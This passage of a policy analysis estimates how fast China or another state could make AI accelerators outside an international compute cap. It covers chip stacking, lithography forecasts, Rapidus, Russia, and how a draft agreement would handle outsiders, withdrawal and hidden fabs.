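Most of the power saving also came from the extra silicon. Huawei replaced one large NPU core and two small ones with four large ones, which can run more slowly and at 0.55 volts instead of 0.85. The lower voltage alone would cut power by 58%, because a circuit's energy use rises with the square of the voltage. Shorter wires and other changes account for the rest. A holdout with spare wafers could get much of this saving by running more ordinary dies at lower voltage.

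The Kirin is also weak evidence that Huawei can fold a large accelerator. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, reports that a teardown showed the chip's lower die is mostly cache memory and input-output circuits. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, compares the design to AMD's method of stacking cache on a processor. Cache is easier to stack than logic because it is regular and designers can include spare rows to replace faulty ones. Qualcomm's reported decision to license the patents suggests that the idea is valuable, but does not show what yield Huawei achieves.

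### Heat

In a stacked chip, heat from one layer has to pass through the other to escape. He Tingbo argues that this matters less than critics think, because shorter wires and lower voltages mean the chip produces less heat. But in her own results, the NPU, graphics processor and fast cores use more power per unit of footprint at full speed than they do in the flat chip.

A phone rarely needs to run at full speed for long, while AI data centre operators try to keep their accelerators busy all day. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds. Huawei could run a folded Ascend slowly to keep it cool, but would then get less computing power from the same silicon. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* also identifies cost and design software as problems. He Tingbo agrees that today's design software can't properly treat two layers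 as one circuit.

Huawei plans to spend several years improving LogicFolding on phone chips. The first Ascend to use it will be the 990, in about 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic two years earlier, using much denser dies.

### The yield penalty for stacking

Bonding whole wafers joins every die to the one opposite it, whether or not both work. If a wafer holds N dies and a share Y of them work, the number of good stacks for each wafer used is

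$$\text{bonded untested} = \frac{N Y^2}{2} \qquad \text{tested first} = \frac{N Y}{2}$$

Testing first therefore multiplies the number of good stacks by 1/Y, which helps most when yields are low. The following table uses the earlier assumption of one fatal defect for every 384 mm² and supposes that bonding itself never fails:

| Area of each die | Die yield | Yield of untested stacks | Good stacks per wafer, untested | Good stacks per wafer, tested first |
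|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 112 | 161 |
| 200 mm² | 59% | 35% | 54 | 91 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 9 | 25 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 4 |

Testing first raises output by 43% for phone-sized dies, almost triples it for 400 mm² dies like those in the Ascend 950, and multiplies it by eight for 800 mm² dies.

Stacking lowers yield when it puts more silicon in each chip, so Huawei could avoid the penalty by splitting the same amount of silicon between stacked dies with a smaller footprint. A flat 400 mm² die yields 35%, and so does a stack of two 200 mm² dies that aren't tested before stacking, because both have 400 mm² of silicon exposed to defects. A wafer would supply 51 working flat dies or 54 working stacks.

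Testing dies before bonding is difficult to combine with LogicFolding. The manufacturer has to cut up at least one of the wafers and place its good dies one at a time. He Tingbo writes that this method is still accurate only to the micrometre level, while the Kirin's layers must be aligned to within half a micrometre. Huawei could use tested dies if it stacked whole blocks with fewer connections between them, but it would lose some of the benefit of shorter wires.

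She claims that bonding yields are already close to 100% because spare connections replace faulty ones. Even if that is true, spare connections can't repair a bad die, although spare cores can, and adding those would raise all the yields in the table.

### Tools for hybrid bonding

Governments have little control over China's access to bonding equipment. Epoch AI lists most of the equipment needed to bond a two-layer chip as uncontrolled, including wafer-to-wafer bonders from the Austrian company EV Group, aligners and most polishing equipment. It also lists the machines that place individual dies as uncontrolled, but TechSoda cites a Taiwanese professor who says the United States, the Netherlands and Japan control them strictly. Any restrictions can't be complete, because China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of those machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to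 45% in the fourth quarter.

Members of an agreement could restrict wafer bonders if Austria cooperated, but bonders would probably be a weak chokepoint. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, and Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. Controls would have more effect on chips with three or more layers, because the equipment for filling vertical connections with copper is already restricted.

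### What each route adds to annual output

The earlier calculation gave Huawei 20,000 wafers a month, a 35% yield for 400 mm² dies and an 80% packaging yield. If memory were no obstacle, that was enough for 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year. Stacking would change the result as follows, again supposing that bonding never fails:

| Design | H100-equivalents per accelerator | Million H100-equivalents a year |
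|---|---|---|
| Two flat dies, as in the Ascend 950 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| The same circuits folded, with a 13% faster clock | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| The same, but folding takes 25% more silicon | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| Four dies in two stacks, tested first | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Four dies in two stacks, untested | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The third row may be the most realistic for a folded Ascend. TechSoda reports that the Kirin's core area shrank to 62.5% of its previous size, so two full layers would use 25% more silicon. Huawei would then have a faster accelerator but make a quarter less computing power in total. In the last row, accelerators are twice as fast but output falls by almost two-thirds.

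Stacking could still make a forbidden training run easier, because fewer, faster accelerators need less networking. It could also help if HBM were scarce and Huawei wanted to get more computing power per gigabyte of memory. But Huawei could do that sooner by putting more unstacked dies in each package, if SMIC had wafers to spare.

A Chinese EUV machine would also add little at first. Suppose an early model exposed 30 wafers an hour and was available half the time. It would make 10,800 exposures a month. If each replaced three DUV exposures, the machine would replace 32,400 DUV exposures a month, about three-quarters of the 43,200 made by the slow DUV scanner considered earlier. If it reached 175 wafers an hour and 60% availability, it would match the output of about five of those scanners.

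Better yield would help more. If EUV removed 30 masks that each spoiled 0.5% of the dies, SMIC would get 16% more good dies from the same wafers. That would raise Huawei's 2.4 million H100-equivalents to about 2.8 million. SMIC's first EUV process might not have denser transistors than N+4, which, without using EUV, should match TSMC's 5 nm process. But if SMIC eventually matched the density of TSMC's N3P at the same yield, the same wafers would supply about 4.8 million H100-equivalents. EUV is therefore a much greater threat to a cap meant to last into the late 2030s than to one meant to last five years.

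Bonding memory directly to logic might matter more than either route, if Huawei can make it work. In today's accelerators, data from the HBM enters through the edges of the logic die. Bonded memory could use the whole face of the die and supply much more data at once. Huawei plans to move in this direction after 2030. If Huawei succeeds, withholding HBM would be less effective. But memory works poorly when hot, and this design would put it against the hottest part of the accelerator.

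## Estimating how long China or another state would need

China already makes enough accelerators to train a forbidden model. It could match Nvidia's output under a one-tenth cap between 2028 and 2031 if ASML keeps servicing its scanners. With only Chinese tools, it would probably need until about 2035. A state with no advanced fab or foreign help would need decades.

### Six stages, some of them in parallel

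To make accelerators that a cap can't reach, a state has to get through six stages:

1. A toolmaker builds a scanner that can print the chip's finest layers.
2. A fab validates the scanner by running production wafers through it.
3. The toolmaker delivers enough scanners for the planned output.
4. The fab installs them and raises its output and yield.
5. Other companies supply memory and packaging for the dies.
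6. The state accumulates as many finished accelerators as its purpose requires.

A fab can't validate a scanner that doesn't work, and it won't order many until it has validated one. But builders can put up the fab while engineers are still testing the scanner, and memory makers don't have to wait for either. The slowest of these parallel efforts sets the date:

$$\text{date} = \max(\text{logic},\ \text{memory},\ \text{packaging}) + \text{finishing lag} + \text{time to build a stock}$$

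Here the logic date is the date when the fab reaches its planned output, and the finishing lag is the five to eight months from starting a wafer to finishing the accelerator.

A complete supply chain is therefore likely to arrive later than a forecast for any single part of it. For example, if an all-domestic line needs Chinese scanners, measuring tools, resist, memory and packaging, and each has an independent 70% chance of being ready by 2032, the chance that all five are ready by then is 17%. The true figure would be higher because one government is pushing all five, but a forecast for scanners alone is still probably too early for the whole line.

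The time needed to validate a new scanner is easy to underestimate. When news of Aishengna's first scanners broke in July, JPMorgan analysts said that a handful of machines proves little about yield, accuracy, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs, according to The Straits Times. TrendForce thinks ASML's real advantage lies in its suppliers and in three decades of feedback from its customers' fabs, which a competitor can't get by copying the machine.

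The time needed to build a stock of chips depends heavily on its size. A run of 10²⁴ operations over 100 days needs only 290 H100-equivalents, but matching everything the capped states own could take years. Suppose a holdout's output reaches the one-tenth cap of 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year in 2030, then doubles annually. If no chips wore out, its stock would match the total Nvidia had made since the start of 2026 in about 2034, or in 2035 if output grew by 50% a year instead.

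### How long a fab takes with every advantage

Japan's Rapidus shows how long a new chipmaker needs when nobody is trying to stop it. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 to make 2 nm chips. It licenses its process from IBM and buys EUV machines from ASML, and the Japanese government is its largest shareholder. More than 150 Rapidus engineers went to New York to learn the process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

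| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Builders break ground in Hokkaido |
| December 2024 | ASML delivers the first EUV machine |
| April 2025 | The machine makes its first exposure and the pilot line starts |
| July 2025 | The first 2 nm transistors work |
| October 2027 – March 2028 | Planned start of production for standard chips |
| April 2028 or later | Planned full-scale production of high-end AI chips |

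The Government of Japan (2024) gave April 2025 as the date for Rapidus's pilot line and 2027 for mass production. Rapidus started the pilot line on time. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has working transistors but is having much more trouble combining them into SRAM, the small memory cells that every advanced processor contains. Rapidus replied that it was still aiming for the second half of fiscal 2027 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three weeks later the company postponed only its high-end AI chips, which were supposed to start at the same time as the standard ones, to fiscal 2028 or later.

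Rapidus will therefore need about six years from its founding to make AI chips in quantity, even without further delays. Stable 2 nm production should cost about ¥5 trillion ($32 billion), and the company's total investment could exceed ¥7 trillion. The Japanese government had committed ¥2.454 trillion by April 2026, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026). It added ¥150 billion of equity in June, according to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026).

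A 7 nm-class fab would be easier to build than a 2 nm one, and SMIC already has a working process, so it wouldn't need the years that Rapidus spent hiring and learning. But Rapidus plans to ship its first products two and a half to three years after its first exposure, and a Chinese fab that has to adapt its process to unfamiliar scanners might also need years.

Money constrains China much less. Goldman Sachs expects spending on fab equipment there to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). In either year, China would spend more on tools than Rapidus needs in total to reach stable production.

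### Why forecasts for Chinese scanners differ

Forecasts for Chinese lithography seem to disagree by a decade, but most of them are about different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | Immersion scanners in high-volume manufacturing | 2028–2031 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV scanners and pre-commercial EUV | By 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese advanced lithography machines | After 2030 |
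| AI Futures Project | Immersion scanners in large-scale commercial use for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 |
| UBS | A viable EUV machine | After about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | EUV in large-scale commercial use for 5 nm chips | 2037–2044 |

The most detailed of these is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published with The Substrate in June 2026. It uses ASML's history as a base rate, a starting estimate drawn from how long a similar effort took, and applies it in two ways.

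One way to estimate the time needed is to look at how long the whole industry took. The first DUV machine for research appeared in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production 30 years later, in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when the Chinese government backed the founding of SMEE, gives 2032. Counting instead from the first DUV machines that ASML and SMEE sold, in 1991 and 2011, gives an interval of 27 years and a date of 2038.

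The other method is to find the ASML machine most similar to China's best and assume that China will progress from there at the pace ASML and its customers did. AI Futures Project judges that the Yuliangsheng scanner SMIC began testing in 2025 is similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to produce a scanner capable of 7 nm, and its customer TSMC needed eleven to use such scanners commercially. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033–2036. For EUV, the first method gives 2038–2044 and this one gives 2037–2039.

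UBS's analysts studied patents on light sources and lasers and concluded that China was about where ASML had been in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. This puts China further behind than AI Futures Project's comparison does, even though UBS's date for DUV is earlier. If China is at ASML's 2004 stage and moves at ASML's pace, it will have a 7 nm-capable scanner in about 2037. UBS's forecast of 2028–2031 is earlier only because it is for making immersion scanners in volume, which is much easier than using them at scale for 7 nm chips. Aishengna could meet that forecast by selling dozens of scanners for 28 nm production while China still depended on ASML to make its accelerators.

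Epoch AI doesn't derive its date of "after 2030", and uses it only to argue that SMIC can't print transistors denser than those of a 5 nm-class process before the end of the decade. The date is compatible with every forecast in the table except Patel's, and even Patel may be counting machines that no fab yet relies on.

The base rates are the best starting point, but they come from a single company. They also reflect how quickly ASML's customers wanted new machines rather than how quickly engineers could have built them. Nobody was ready to make 7 nm chips in 2010, so ASML had no reason to hurry. China can also learn from ASML's machines and former staff. AI Futures Project accepts this as a reason to expect a faster schedule and adds espionage as another, since Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times.

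It also gives good reasons to expect slower progress. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and some of the most important were world leaders before EUV existed. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the DUV resists used in China. SMIC has less experience than TSMC and may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a bad wafer.

A group of Chinese academics and executives has proposed a national target that falls between the forecasts. In the journal *Science & Technology Review*, they call for stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line with only Chinese tools, as a goal for the five-year plan that ends in 2030. AI Futures Project infers that meeting this goal would lead to large-scale 7 nm production in the early 2030s. That seems to be the earliest date worth planning for, though not the most likely.

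Two pieces of evidence published since the June forecast slightly favour the earlier half of the 2032–2038 range. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna has delivered its first five scanners, though The Information had reported three days earlier that deliveries were still to come. And according to Ma, SMEE said in November that its non-immersion scanners had processed more than 10 million wafers on customers' production lines, running over 92% of the time. If SMEE counts every exposure as a wafer, one machine exposing 100 an hour would need about 12.4 years to reach that total, so a few machines could have done it in a few years. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the company and contradicts AI Futures Project's finding that SMEE had sold almost none of these scanners. If it is true, Chinese fabs have begun to trust domestic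 scanners with easier layers.

AI could also shorten the work. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and AI Futures Project thinks coding agents could already help write such code and better simulations could replace some physical tests. It doesn't measure the effect, which it calls a large source of uncertainty. Rapidus feeds data from every wafer into AI models meant to improve yield faster, but it still missed its summer target for SRAM. This is weak evidence that physical experiments will remain the bottleneck, since Rapidus might have done worse without the models.

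### China with a serviced foreign fleet

This is China's position today. It has the scanners, SMIC has validated them, and its fabs are running, so the timing depends on memory supply. Epoch AI forecasts about 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028. If output then rose to 3 million in 2030, the low end of the earlier estimate, Huawei would pass the one-tenth cap around mid-2029. If it rose to 12 million, Huawei would pass the cap in late 2028. With half the expected HBM yield in both years, Huawei would not pass it until about the end of 2030.

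A government that accepted slower memory could get there in 2028, since SMIC's 20,000 wafers a month would be enough at a 35% die yield. CXMT's delays could make any of the HBM dates a year later. A reasonable range is therefore 2028–2031, and the main assumption is that CXMT expands roughly as planned.

China's fleet of DUV scanners could also grow before a cap begins. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes Chinese companies aggressively buying advanced DUV machines that export rules bar only named firms from buying. The buying has since slowed, and China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second. China can absorb the slowdown because it already has several times as many scanners as its most advanced logic production needs.

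### China without servicing or parts

If ASML withdrew, China would start with the same output, but its scanner fleet would shrink. In the earlier illustration, China starts with 270 capable scanners, and half of those remaining fail each year. Making 20,000 logic wafers a month takes about 20 slow scanners. The number of immersion exposures a DRAM wafer needs is unpublished. If it is 15, the 100,000 HBM wafers a month that CXMT should be starting by the end of 2028 would take about another 35 scanners. The total would then be 55, and the fleet would fall to that level after 2.3 years. If a DRAM wafer needs 30 exposures, the total would be 90, and the fleet would fall to that level after 1.6 years.

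Under the MATCH Act's longest timetable, servicing could end in August 2027. On these assumptions, China could sustain the output planned for 2028 until some time in 2029 if its other immersion fabs gave up their machines. It could last longer by using slower memory. Matching the one-tenth cap with slower memory would take about 42 scanners, and the fleet would still have that many in spring 2030.

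China could therefore match the capped states for a year or two and then fall behind again, until Chinese scanners replaced ASML's. When it fell behind would depend mainly on how fast ASML's scanners fail without servicing. Some experts expect most of them to stop within a year, and if they are right, China's output would collapse in 2028. Even then, China could use the accelerators it had already made for forbidden runs for as long as they lasted.

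### China with only Chinese scanners

An all-domestic line has to pass through every stage. In a fast schedule, Aishengna delivers 5 scanners in 2026 and 20 per year from 2027, for a total of 45 by the end of 2028, slightly more than the 42 needed to match the one-tenth cap with slower memory. SMIC and CXMT finish validating the scanners for the finest layers in 2029, reach full output a year later, and produce finished accelerators at the full rate in the second half of 2031. This schedule requires every stage to go well, including the supply of resist and measuring tools.

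In a slow schedule, Chinese scanners enter large-scale use for 7 nm chips only in 2038, at the late end of AI Futures Project's range, and the rest of the line takes until 2040. Around 2035 seems most likely. China's ability to learn from ASML should make the date earlier than the base rate suggests, but having to replace every other foreign input delays it, perhaps by as much.

A state could make enough chips for one training run without the whole industry it would need to match the capped level of production. Even at a die yield of 10%, a wafer would supply 5 or 6 Ascend 950s after packaging losses. A run of 10²⁴ operations over 100 days would need about 100 wafers, and one slow scanner can handle 960 a month. The same scanner could process enough wafers for a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 11 months.

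The line might not have to reach 7 nm. Nvidia's V100, a 2017 accelerator made on a 12 nm process without EUV, performs up to 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. About 2,300 of them would match the performance of 290 H100s. If China met the proposed target of stable 14 nm production by 2030, it could make accelerators of that kind without foreign scanners. An all-domestic line could therefore pass the absolute test between about 2028 and 2033, years before its output mattered to the world's total.

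### A state with no advanced fab

Russia is an example of a state trying to build lithography machines under sanctions. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) has worked on chipmaking equipment since 2021 and began selling Russia's first domestic lithography machine in 2026, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026). The machine prints 350 nm features. Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* notes that Intel used 350 nm technology for its Pentium processors in the mid-1990s and that Russian chipmakers already work at 90–250 nm. ZNTC had expected to finish a 130 nm machine in 2026 but now plans to start producing it in 2027.

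Russia's longer-term plans are more ambitious and less credible. One institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences had planned a 7 nm-class scanner for 2028. A newer roadmap from the Academy's Institute of Microstructure Physics does not reach processes below 10 nm until 2037, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*. The roadmap proposes EUV machines that use a wavelength of 11.2 nm instead of ASML's 13.5 nm, so Russia would have to develop its own mirrors and light source.

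The machine Russia plans for 2026–2028 would expose a little over five wafers an hour, with an overlay error of 10 nm, according to SemiMedia (2025). If it ran 60% of the time and each wafer needed ten exposures, it would support only about 200 wafers of 40 nm chips a month. Russia also doesn't make the machines for etching, deposition, measurement and inspection, or even some of the equipment for ultrapure air and water, as Tom's Hardware notes.

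The industry took about 23 years to get from 350 nm to commercial 7 nm chips. At that pace Russia would reach 7 nm in about 2049, and to meet its 2037 target it would have to move twice as fast. Even the 2049 date assumes that Russia would also build all the other tools. A state in this position could not outproduce the capped states within the useful life of an agreement, but it could still pass the absolute test with chips it already owned or smuggled in.

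Russia would do far better to buy from China. If China stayed outside a cap and sold its older scanners, Russia could skip building its own, and if China sold it accelerators, Russia could skip every stage of production. Estimates for other holdouts therefore depend mostly on what China is willing to export.

### The four cases compared

The table assumes a cap at a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output. "Level" means equal in rated computing power made per year.

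| Starting point | Enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations | Level with the capped output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, scanners serviced | Now | 2028–2031 | CXMT's expansion |
| China, servicing ends in 2027 | Now | Briefly in 2028–2030, or 2031–2040 with Chinese scanners | How fast ASML's scanners fail |
| China, Chinese scanners only | 2028–2033 | 2031–2040, most likely about 2035 | When they can print 7 nm chips in volume |
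| No advanced fab and no foreign help | 2040s with its own chips | Not within the life of a cap | That China sells it neither chips nor tools |

By the relative test, China with a working foreign fleet undermines a cap at one-tenth of Nvidia's output from the start, because it already makes 38% as much computing power as the cap would allow Nvidia. Under a cap at half of Nvidia's output, China would probably not match Nvidia's capped output before 2030.

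### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics of export controls think China will stop needing foreign tools sooner because of them. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry institute in Beijing, told Ma that China would keep substituting domestic products for foreign ones whether Washington tightened or relaxed its rules. He also expected much greater breakthroughs within three years.

Equipment purchases partly support the critics. Chinese toolmakers' share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, after the American controls of October 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. The memory maker YMTC used to buy about half of its equipment from American suppliers and is now moving to fabs built mostly with Chinese tools, TrendForce reports. Without the controls, YMTC would have had little reason to risk that change.

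Lithography fits the same pattern. ASML could still sell many immersion scanners in China, while American companies lost more of their access in etching and deposition. Domestic companies have a much smaller share of purchases in lithography than in those two categories. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic scanner in its fab. But scanners are much harder to build than etching machines, so the controls alone can't explain the difference in market share.

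Some of the substitution would have happened anyway. The Chinese government supported SMEE from 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015, years before the United States blocked the sale of an EUV machine. SMEE's failures over most of that period show that government support without customers achieved little. The export controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers but not expertise, and in March 2026 SMIC's co-founder and the heads of three other Chinese companies still called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

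The argument that controls have widened the gap is based on output. Epoch AI concludes that they have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive by limiting its memory, scanners and manufacturing process at the same time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the gap between the chips that the rules restrict and those that anyone may buy. It estimates that a recent loosening of the rules could shrink this gap from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. Nvidia's chips have doubled in 16-bit speed every 1.43 years, so the change would reduce a buyer's lag from about 6.5 years to 2.6. This shows how much China gains from access to foreign chips, but not how fast it can learn to make its own.

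Both effects are probably real, so whether controls help a cap depends on how long the cap has to last. Suppose a servicing ban led China to complete an all-domestic line in 2032 instead of 2035. China would make fewer accelerators from about 2029 until the new line was ready, but from 2032 other governments could no longer constrain it by withholding scanners. The ban would therefore help a cap that ends in 2031, but it is doubtful that it would help one meant to last until 2040. TNW argues that Europe's strongest leverage over Chinese chipmaking could end in two to five years in any case, but this is true only if UBS's milestone includes scanners good enough for 7 nm.

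### What a cap would change

These base rates all come from periods when the leaders kept improving their chips. At Nvidia's historical pace, a competitor with constant unit sales has to raise the speed of each chip by 62% a year to keep its share. A cap on total computing power would remove that pressure. China could then catch up with the capped states by repeating what they had already done, using machines and designs that would be obsolete without a cap.

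A cap would also affect the companies China is trying to copy. ASML is considering another 30% increase in its immersion capacity in 2028, after the one planned for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Under a cap, ASML would probably cancel some of that expansion but keep most of its business, because AI chips use only a small share of advanced wafers. Memory makers would be affected more, since nearly all HBM goes into AI chips.

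The engineers those companies no longer needed could help China more than any machine. In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, surveyed seven industry experts, who rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. People in the Shenzhen EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been almost impossible without former ASML staff.

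Scarcity would also help Huawei. If Nvidia could make only a tenth as many accelerators, buyers in countries outside the agreement would pay more for Huawei's Ascend chips and put up with worse software. Huawei and SMIC would earn more from each wafer, and customers would find and report faults that the companies now have to discover themselves. The published forecasts all assume an open race, so none of them accounts for this. Under a strict cap, the earlier halves of their ranges for China therefore deserve more weight.

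## Choosing how an agreement deals with fabs beyond its reach

A strict cap that left China out could help Huawei and SMIC catch up, so the people who draft an agreement have to decide how it treats Chinese fabs. They have at least four choices:

1. Make China a founding member and monitor its fabs like everyone else's.
2. Cap production in allied countries only, and tighten China's supply of tools and memory.
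3. Let the cap rise as China's output rises.
4. Limit how people use chips instead of relying on limits to production.

### Making China a founding member

In the MIRI draft, China and the United States would run the agreement together. Inspectors would monitor SMIC and CXMT, and Chinese accelerators would count toward any limit. Other countries could refuse to join, but MIRI argues that this wouldn't defeat the agreement, because a country would need many advanced chips to train a forbidden model, and members would control nearly every way of getting them. Members would refuse to sell it chips or chipmaking tools, and would monitor their own data centres so that it couldn't secretly rent chips there. The chips it already owned would gradually break or become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere.

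If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The evidence supports this, since a state such as Russia would need Chinese chips or tools, which Chinese membership would cut off. But the argument doesn't cover a coalition without China, and MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

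MIRI wants its agreement to include at least as many countries as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing that treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Four failures in more than fifty years may be a good record for nuclear weapons, but MIRI's agreement would need a better one because its supporters think a single failure could kill everyone.

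### Rules for countries outside

Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made on a 28 nm or better process, which would include the main processors in phones and PCs. MIRI adds import bans on outsiders' AI services and restrictions on their access to raw materials for chipmaking. If these measures failed, members could stop outsiders from renting AI chips at all.

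Countries that joined could also make and own AI chips under supervision, and poorer members would get technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters. For a small country, joining is probably better than trying to build an AI industry alone. If China stayed out, it would have much more to lose from the 28 nm rule, since today's export controls still let it buy older-node technology. It would also have more ways to retaliate, and members would lose one of their largest markets.

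### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During the 12-month notice period, it would have to hand over or disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The draft defines 28 nm as advanced, so China could lose most of its immersion scanners, including those used to make phone chips and memory. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

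They also mention stronger measures. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or require chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Members could also put their clusters in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. These measures apply to chips made under the agreement, but a state that kept its fabs could make new chips without any locks.

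### How quickly a departing member could build up chips

Suppose a member has enough logic, memory and packaging capacity to make 1 million H100-equivalents a year, and it leaves without notice. A wafer takes five to eight months to become a finished accelerator. Until the first new wafers are ready, the state gets only the accelerators already in production, at the rate the cap allowed. After t months it has

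$$\text{new chips} = q \times \min(t, L) + C \times \max(t - L,\ 0)$$

where q is the monthly output the cap allowed, C is the full monthly capacity of about 83,000, and L is the production lag in months. The ranges below are for lags of eight and five months:

| Time since leaving | Fabs had been idle | Fabs had run at a tenth of capacity | Fabs had run at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0–83,000 | 50,000–125,000 | 500,000 |
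| 12 months | 330,000–580,000 | 400,000–625,000 | 1 million |
| 24 months | 1.3–1.6 million | 1.4–1.6 million | 2 million |

Holding the fabs to a tenth of their capacity reduces the number of new chips by 75–90% after six months, but only by 20–30% after two years. A limit on production therefore delays a breakout by months. To delay it by years, the agreement would have to limit fab capacity. Limiting capacity would be easier for HBM than for logic, because phones also need logic chips. However, building accelerators with slower memory would get around a limit on HBM.

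The draft is meant to control capacity through equipment sales. Selling equipment for AI chips would require the Executive Council's consensus, even within one country, so the United States could stop the Chinese toolmaker Aishengna from selling SMIC a scanner. But members could freely trade equipment for other advanced chips, and a fab can use the same scanner to make both kinds. Negotiators would have to close this gap in an annex.

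The table also leaves out the chips a state already has in its monitored data centres. Five years of production at a tenth of capacity would give it 500,000 chips, at least four times as many as its fabs would add in the first six months. If the state seized these chips, it could start a forbidden run immediately.

At 40% utilisation, the chips made in one month at full capacity could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 35 days. A state that left the agreement with idle fabs and no chips could therefore finish such a run seven to ten months later. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit, would take 11 days on the first day's output, so other governments would have only that long to notice and respond.

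### Using force against a nuclear power

The draft would let members respond with "Protective Actions", normally starting with trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

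Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but China does, and an attack on an SMIC fab could start a war between nuclear powers. Members would promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, but a state that had left the agreement wouldn't be bound by that promise.

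Scher and colleagues reply that an explicit threat makes deterrence work better, and that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would be willing to use limited force to prevent it. That may be true of the leaders making the threat, but a government that has decided to build superintelligence presumably doesn't believe it would kill everyone, so it might not believe that others would risk a nuclear war to stop the project. The threat of force seems credible against a small country that both Washington and Beijing oppose. Against China, it would be safer to rely on measures taken before a breakout, such as limits on HBM capacity and kill switches in existing clusters.

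### Whether an undeclared fab could stay hidden

Hidden fabs are mainly a problem if China joins the agreement, because a country outside it can build fabs openly. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could secretly produce frontier AI chips today, because the fabs required are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. As dangerous models come to need less computing power, a smaller and simpler fab would be enough, and one could feasibly be built in secret. They still think such a fab would be easier to find than a hidden data centre large enough to break the same rule.

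Their judgement is about frontier chips, but a forbidden training run may not need those. One slow scanner could process enough 7 nm-class wafers in a year to make the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations. But a working fab also needs etching, deposition and inspection machines, specialised chemicals, experienced engineers, and other plants to supply memory and packaging. Investigators could look for any of these.

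Satellite images can show construction, large buildings and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Those figures don't apply directly to fabs. Electricity records can reveal a large, constant load if the local utility cooperates. Neither method shows which chips a known fab is making, so both would be most useful for choosing sites to inspect.

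Inspectors inside a declared fab could follow chips through packaging and assembly. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise accelerators by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices. They would have to check the circuits as well as the memory, because Huawei's Ascend 950PR apparently has no HBM.

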